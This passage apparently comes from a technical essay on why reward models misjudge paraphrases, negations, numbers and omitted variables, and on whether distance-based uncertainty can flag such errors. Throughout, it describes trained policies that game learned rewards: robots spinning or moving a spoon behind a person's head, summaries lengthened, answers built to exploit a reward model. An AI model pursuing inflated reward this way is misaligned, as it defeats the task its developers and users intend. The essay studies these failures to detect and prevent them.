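Reward models for robots have the same weakness. Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, collected 2,390 recordings of real robots and 21,673 rewordings of their instructions. In one example, changing "Pick radish, then place in pink bowl" to "After picking radish, place in pink bowl" changed the score from failure to success. They also replaced descriptions of an action with descriptions of its result, and the reverse. With these rewordings, GPT-5.1, a general-purpose model that newer ones have since replaced, gave 30% of the recordings both a failing and a passing score. RoboReward-4B, a much smaller model trained on scored robot recordings, did so for 8.6%.

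Training can reduce the problem directly. When Wu and colleagues trained a reward model to give paraphrases similar scores, the fall in chat accuracy shrank from 15.3 to 7.9 points. The model also became more robust to kinds of rewriting absent from its training, but its accuracy on the original chat questions dropped by 3 points. Someone had to specify which differences the model should ignore, and a distance does not provide that information.

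### Near but decisive

Text embeddings are meant to place texts by meaning instead of wording, but they often miss small changes that matter. In *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025) give the example of blood pressure, where 120/80 is normal and 180/110 is dangerous. Each question in their test, such as "Who owns over 15% of the company?", comes with two answers that differ only in the number, here 20% and 5%. Thirteen embedding models placed the correct answer closer to the question 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The best result for any model and number format was 74%.

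Negation causes similar trouble. Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, compared the sentence "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with a paraphrase and with its own negation. Eight of nine embedding models placed the negation closer to the original than the paraphrase was, and the ninth placed them equally close. In one of the eight, the original's similarity was 0.82 to the paraphrase and 0.94 to the negation.

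These similarities would give a Gaussian process misleading error bars. If every embedding has length 1, the squared distance between two of them is 2 minus twice their similarity. The table assumes an RBF kernel with a lengthscale of 0.5 and a prior variance of 1. It also assumes that a person reports a reward of exactly 1 for the original sentence.

| Sentence | Similarity to the original | Expected reward | Standard deviation |
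|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 0.82 | 0.49 | 0.87 |
| Negation | 0.94 | 0.79 | 0.62 |

The model predicts nearly as high a reward for the false sentence as for the true one, and its uncertainty is lower for the false sentence than for the paraphrase. No lengthscale can reverse the order of these uncertainties, because the RBF correlation always falls with distance.

A decisive word also has less influence in a longer text. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) compares two long sentences about research grants that differ only in the words "very well". Their similarity is 0.96, and negating one sentence raises it to 0.98. Reward models usually score answers much longer than a sentence.

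Training on rewards could teach a network to separate such texts, but it does so slowly. With a linear head θ, one step of gradient descent on a comparison changes θ by

η(1 − p)(z⁺ − z⁻)

where η is the step size, p is the predicted probability of the observed choice, and z⁺ and z⁻ are the embeddings of the winner and loser. The winner's lead therefore grows by η(1 − p)‖z⁺ − z⁻‖². If two answers that differ in one digit are 0.2 apart and two unrelated answers are 2 apart, the same step raises the lead 100 times less for the first pair. *When Distance Distracts* (2025) finds a similar link when training changes the whole language model. In Gemma 2B, the size of the lead's gradient has a correlation of 0.93 with the distance between the two answers' final representations.

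Distance from the training data can miss a detail that decides whether a robot succeeds, such as a slipping grip. O'Mahoney and Havoutis measured the average distance from each camera image to its ten nearest neighbours in the policy's training data, using features from the policy's vision encoder. They then tested how well this distance separated failed runs from successful ones. The score, where 0.5 again means guessing, was 0.94 on a task with an Ethernet cable but only 0.66 on one with a pen lid, and 0.56 for single moments of the pen-lid task. In the pen-lid failures, the robot takes hold correctly and then loses its grip, which is hard to see in the image.

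### Drift along a feature that once predicted reward

Policies trained against the ensembles of Eisenstein and colleagues doubled the length of their summaries. A large change like this in one feature can be hard to detect in a distance that combines many. Suppose 100 independent features, including length, describe an answer, and each has a standard deviation of 1 among the judged answers. An ordinary answer is typically 14.1 units from a judged one, and an answer five standard deviations longer than average is typically 15.0 units away. Distances between ordinary answers vary by about 1 unit, so the extreme length does not stand out.

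Giving answer length its own, shorter lengthscale would make the drift visible. But if longer answers were steadily better across the range of lengths judged, fitting to the comparisons favours a long lengthscale, which hides the drift.

Such drift often starts with causal confusion, in which a model attributes reward to a feature that merely accompanied it. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied this in three simulated robot tasks. They trained reward models on 52,326 comparisons generated from a known true reward, then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true one.

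| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new comparisons | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In the feeding task, nearly all the judged trajectories approached the mouth from the front. The reward model learned to reward a smaller signed difference between the spoon and mouth positions, when it should have rewarded a smaller absolute difference. Moving the spoon forward reduces both at first. Past the mouth, the signed difference becomes negative and keeps falling, so the robot got more reward by moving the spoon behind the person's head. In the reaching task, fast movement correlated slightly with reward in the training data, and the robot learned to fold its arm and spin.

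Distance from the data could plausibly have flagged the spinning, because Tien and colleagues found that optimisation took the robot into states absent from the comparisons. They added a penalty for divergence between the states the policy visited and those in the comparisons, which they estimated with a second network. The policy again found ways to raise its score without doing the task, and performance got even worse. A learned measure of unfamiliarity can have errors of its own, which the optimiser can exploit.

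Asking better questions does not reliably remove the confusion either. In *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024) simulated an agent that carries a glass of water across a grid. The water ripples as the agent moves and settles when it stops. Still water therefore predicts success in trajectories that end at the goal, and a reward model can learn to reward standing still anywhere.

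The reward model was a neural network with a probability distribution over its weights. On the simplest task, choosing questions by information gain gave an average return of 7.3 over five runs, against 12.9 for standard training. The results varied so much between runs that this difference means little, but information gain often failed to beat standard training on the other tasks too. Placing each new trajectory in a complete ranking raised the average on the simplest task to 18.1. This method had the highest average return on five of Chen and colleagues' six tasks, though the statistical evidence is weak.

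An agent standing still in the wrong place combines two familiar conditions, still water and a distant goal, that most judged trajectories do not combine. A Gaussian process with a local kernel would be uncertain about this combination if its features included both the water and the agent's position. If they included only the water, standing still would have the same features everywhere.

### A variable the features leave out

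When the features omit a relevant variable, like the pedestrian in the driving example, two options can have very different rewards even though the distance between them is exactly zero. Tien and colleagues tested this by hiding the food from the reward model in the feeding task. The success rate fell from 97.3% to 4.0%. The robot still brought the spoon to the person's mouth but spilled the food on the way. Without the food among its features, the reward model could not distinguish a full spoon from an empty one.

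The same happens with text when an answer's value depends on something outside the text. "Take two tablets" may be right for an adult and dangerous for a small child. If the prompt doesn't mention the patient's age, the reward model receives the same input in both cases.

The size of the error bar then depends on who judged the examples. If all the judges had adults in mind, the error bar becomes small, and it stays small when the answer goes to a child's parent. Suppose instead that half had adults in mind and half had children, and that the first group prefers "take two tablets" to "take half a tablet" with probability 0.95 and the second with probability 0.05. The model learns a probability of 0.5 and, with enough comparisons, treats all the remaining variance as aleatoric. A penalty on epistemic uncertainty would therefore not reflect this variance, although adding the patient's age to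 the input would remove most of it.

### Raw inputs or learned features

Distance in raw inputs, such as pixels or words, counts every change, so it raises false alarms about irrelevant ones such as new lighting or paraphrases. Distance in features trained to predict reward can ignore these changes, but nothing in training makes the network keep information that did not affect people's choices. A property that never mattered in the comparisons may matter once an agent starts changing it, and distance in the learned features can miss that change.

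Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that learned features can fail to distinguish new kinds of input from the training data. They trained an image classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. Telling cats from aeroplanes and trucks does not require the features that separate cats from dogs, so the classifier's representations of cats and dogs overlapped. Distance in the learned features detected the dogs with a score of 0.537, barely better than guessing.

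To test how well any distance measure could do, they also trained a linear classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images. Even with examples of both, it could not fully separate the harder unfamiliar sets from the familiar images. For DINOv2, a very large vision network pretrained on internet images, the error was still above 5% on the hardest comparison.

Even when some features distinguish unfamiliar inputs from the training data, irrelevant features can obscure the difference. Keeping only the most informative directions in feature space for a given set of unfamiliar inputs raised the detection score by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the best directions for one set made detection worse for others, and developers do not know in advance which kind of novelty will occur.

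Li and colleagues conclude that these methods test whether an input has unusual features, when they should test whether it comes from a different source. For a reward model, however, the concern is whether the score is wrong, not where the input came from. A paraphrase written by another model comes from a new source but needs no warning. Similarly, features that don't distinguish two kinds of input are harmless if people value both kinds equally.

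They also object that epistemic uncertainty becomes less useful for detection as training data accumulate. In their test, a Laplace approximation on a classifier's last layer became worse at detecting unfamiliar images as the number of familiar ones grew. This weakness affects models with a fixed number of weights, such as linear reward heads and SNGP. An exact Gaussian process with a local kernel avoids it, but still fails when familiar and unfamiliar inputs have the same features.

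Flagging new inputs may also be the wrong goal, since developers often want a model to handle them correctly. When Li and colleagues trained a classifier to be uncertain about a collection of outside images, its accuracy on altered versions of familiar images fell by more than 10%. A reward model trained this way might become better at detecting garbled text but worse at judging paraphrases.

### Where else a distance could come from

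Pretrained embeddings are one way around the dilemma. A model trained on a broad range of text or images is likely to retain many features that a small set of comparisons would not teach, and pretraining improved detection in Charpentier and colleagues' experiments. But pretraining also fixes how much each difference between inputs contributes to the distance. General text embeddings give great weight to topic and little to negation or numbers.

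Embeddings sometimes contain the relevant information but give it too little weight. Cao improved how embedding models handle negation, without retraining them, by giving more weight to the dimensions that responded to it. This required example sentences with their paraphrases and negations, so someone first had to decide that negation mattered. Cao applies the new weights only to tasks that depend on negation, because other tasks need the original emphasis on topic.

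The choice of layer can matter as much as the choice of model. O'Mahoney and Havoutis computed the same nearest-neighbour distance from features taken before and after their policy's language model. The average score for predicting failed runs was 0.82 with the earlier features and 0.57 with the later ones. On one benchmark the later features scored 0.31, which means failed runs were usually closer to the training data than successful ones.

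Auxiliary reconstruction trains a network to rebuild its input from its internal representation, in addition to its main task, so that the representation retains more information. Postels and colleagues see an advantage over spectral normalisation, which ties the representation to one fixed measure of distance between inputs. But when Charpentier and colleagues tested reconstruction, features that did not help with the main task could still collapse completely. It made predictions more accurate on altered handwritten digits but not on altered photographs, which are more complex, and it did not improve the detection of unfamiliar inputs.

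Even perfect reconstruction would not guarantee a useful distance. A representation that stores an input (x, y) as (x, 0.001y) loses no information, since multiplying the second number by 1,000 recovers y, but a change of 100 in y moves the representation by only 0.1. Reconstruction also tends to favour whatever takes up the most space, so it may miss small details, such as the few pixels that show the food on a spoon or one wrong digit in a long answer.

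When people choose the features, they decide directly what counts as similar. Tien and colleagues greatly improved their reaching robot by removing features unrelated to the true reward. This didn't help their feeding robot, because the task needed the misleading feature, the position of the spoon relative to the mouth. Their scratching robot improved greatly after they added a feature that recorded whether it had scratched successfully, which the reward model had failed to learn from the lower-level measurements. Human-chosen features work when someone foresees what will matter, and the hidden food shows what can go wrong when a feature is left out.

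Some recent methods directly teach a reward model which differences matter. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) uses a language model to write pairs of answers that differ mainly in one attribute relevant to quality. It also includes pairs in which both answers are irrelevant to the question and labels them as ties, so the reward model learns not to reward bullet points when the content is irrelevant. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) splits the representation into a part that should affect the reward and a part that should not. On mathematics answers, the resulting model's average reward hardly varied with length (a standard deviation of 0.03 across lengths normalised from 0 to 1).

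If the reward does not change as answers get longer, the policy has no incentive to lengthen them, and no uncertainty estimate is needed to prevent it. Methods that keep the reward flat in this way still depend on a list of relevant attributes, so they offer little protection against a feature that nobody listed and that did not vary in the comparisons. Epistemic uncertainty would be most useful for such features.

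### Closer to the data but less certain

Closeness and certainty can also move in opposite directions. In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) trained the language model Qwen3-14B on preference comparisons with three values of a parameter β. A higher β is meant to keep the policy closer to its starting point. They then trained each resulting policy further against an ensemble of three small reward models, using school mathematics problems with known answers.

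As β rose from 0.31 to 2.38, the cosine distance (1 minus the similarity) between the policies' answers and the reward models' training data fell from about 0.175 to 0.163. The ensemble's disagreement rose from 1.80 to 2.03 and then 2.09, although it should have fallen if distance alone determined uncertainty.

The paper's perfect rank correlations come from only three settings, and three values fall into any given order one time in six by chance. Also, the distances describe the policies before the further training, whereas the disagreement is an average over that training, during which the answers could have changed.

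Sahoo and colleagues measured distance crudely, from each answer to the centroid (the average position) of a sample of the training examples. Like the average distance in the original definition of distance awareness, this distance can be small even when an answer is far from every judged answer. The training data cover many subjects, so their centroid may not resemble any real answer. The error bars of a Gaussian process with a local kernel might have widened along with the ensemble's disagreement. In O'Mahoney and Havoutis's robot tests, distance to the nearest examples predicted failure better than distance to fitted averages in the same features (0.82 against 0.71).

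The paper's explanation is also inconsistent, because its introduction and conclusion attribute reward hacking to answers outside the training distribution, while its measurements show the answers moving closer to that distribution. The experiment supports the narrower conclusion that a small average distance from the centre of the data does not guarantee that reward models will agree.

### Good enough to rank

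Error bars can be wrong in many individual cases and still be useful, provided they rank options by risk of error better than the developer's alternatives do. Suppose a reward model has misjudged 100 of 1,000 answers, and people have time to check 100. The table shows how many misjudged answers they would find if they checked the 100 answers with the widest error bars. It assumes that the uncertainty follows a bell curve of the same width for the misjudged answers as for the rest.

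| Chance that a misjudged answer ranks as more uncertain than a correct one | Misjudged answers found |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 10 |
| 0.57 | 14 |
| 0.67 | 23 |
| 0.82 | 41 |

The last three values are average scores from the robot tests: 0.57 for the later features, 0.67 for the better features at single moments, and 0.82 for the same features over whole runs. Even a score of 0.67 would more than double the number of errors found by random checks. But random checks are an easy baseline to beat, and they are the only baseline Xu and colleagues used when they sent uncertain pairs to a second judge.

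O'Mahoney and Havoutis tested their distance against several alternatives, including the variation among actions sampled from the policy, which averaged only 0.58 over whole runs. They then used the distance as a reward, giving the robot more for staying near familiar images. The average success rate across the standard simulated tasks and seven altered sets rose from 75.1% to 78.4%, compared with 77.2% for a reward based only on success and failure. They kept a large penalty for failed runs because a robot rewarded only for familiarity could remain in its starting position. They also note that a robot recovering from a mistake may have to pass through unfamiliar states.

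For language models, the best support comes from Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*. Their reward model compresses each answer into a representation that keeps only what predicts people's preferences. Across four language models and 15 datasets, answers that GPT-4 identified as exploiting the reward model consistently lay far from the starting policy's answers in this representation. They used Mahalanobis distance, which gives more weight to deviations in directions where ordinary answers vary little. Penalizing this distance also improved the trained policies.

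Features trained on reward are well suited to detecting inflated scores, even though they discard information, because an optimiser can raise the reward only by moving along features that affect it. With a linear head θ, an answer that scores Δ higher than another must be at least Δ/‖θ‖ away from it in feature space. If ‖θ‖ = 2, an answer that scores 6 points above every judged answer is at least 3 units from all of them.

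Distance measures are much less suited to detecting damage that does not affect the score. If a policy starts inventing references, and the reward model never learned to distinguish real references from false ones, the reward model's features may not change. Part of the distance may also reflect the high score itself, in which case a cap on the reward would catch the same answers with less computation. Miao and colleagues measure distance from the starting policy's answers, so their result does not show directly that distance from the judged examples would work as well.

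A filter that catches only some of the strange answers can still help considerably. In the introductory example of best-of-1,000 sampling, ten strange answers had errors with a standard deviation of 2, and the chosen answer was overrated by about 3 points. If a distance penalty excluded eight of the ten, the expected overrating would fall to about 1.6. Wrongly excluding 200 of the 990 familiar answers would do almost no harm, because hundreds of equally good ones would remain.

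The penalty's misses do more harm in reinforcement learning. The two strange answers it missed may share a fault that the features do not represent, and a policy trained on their high scores would produce more answers with that fault.
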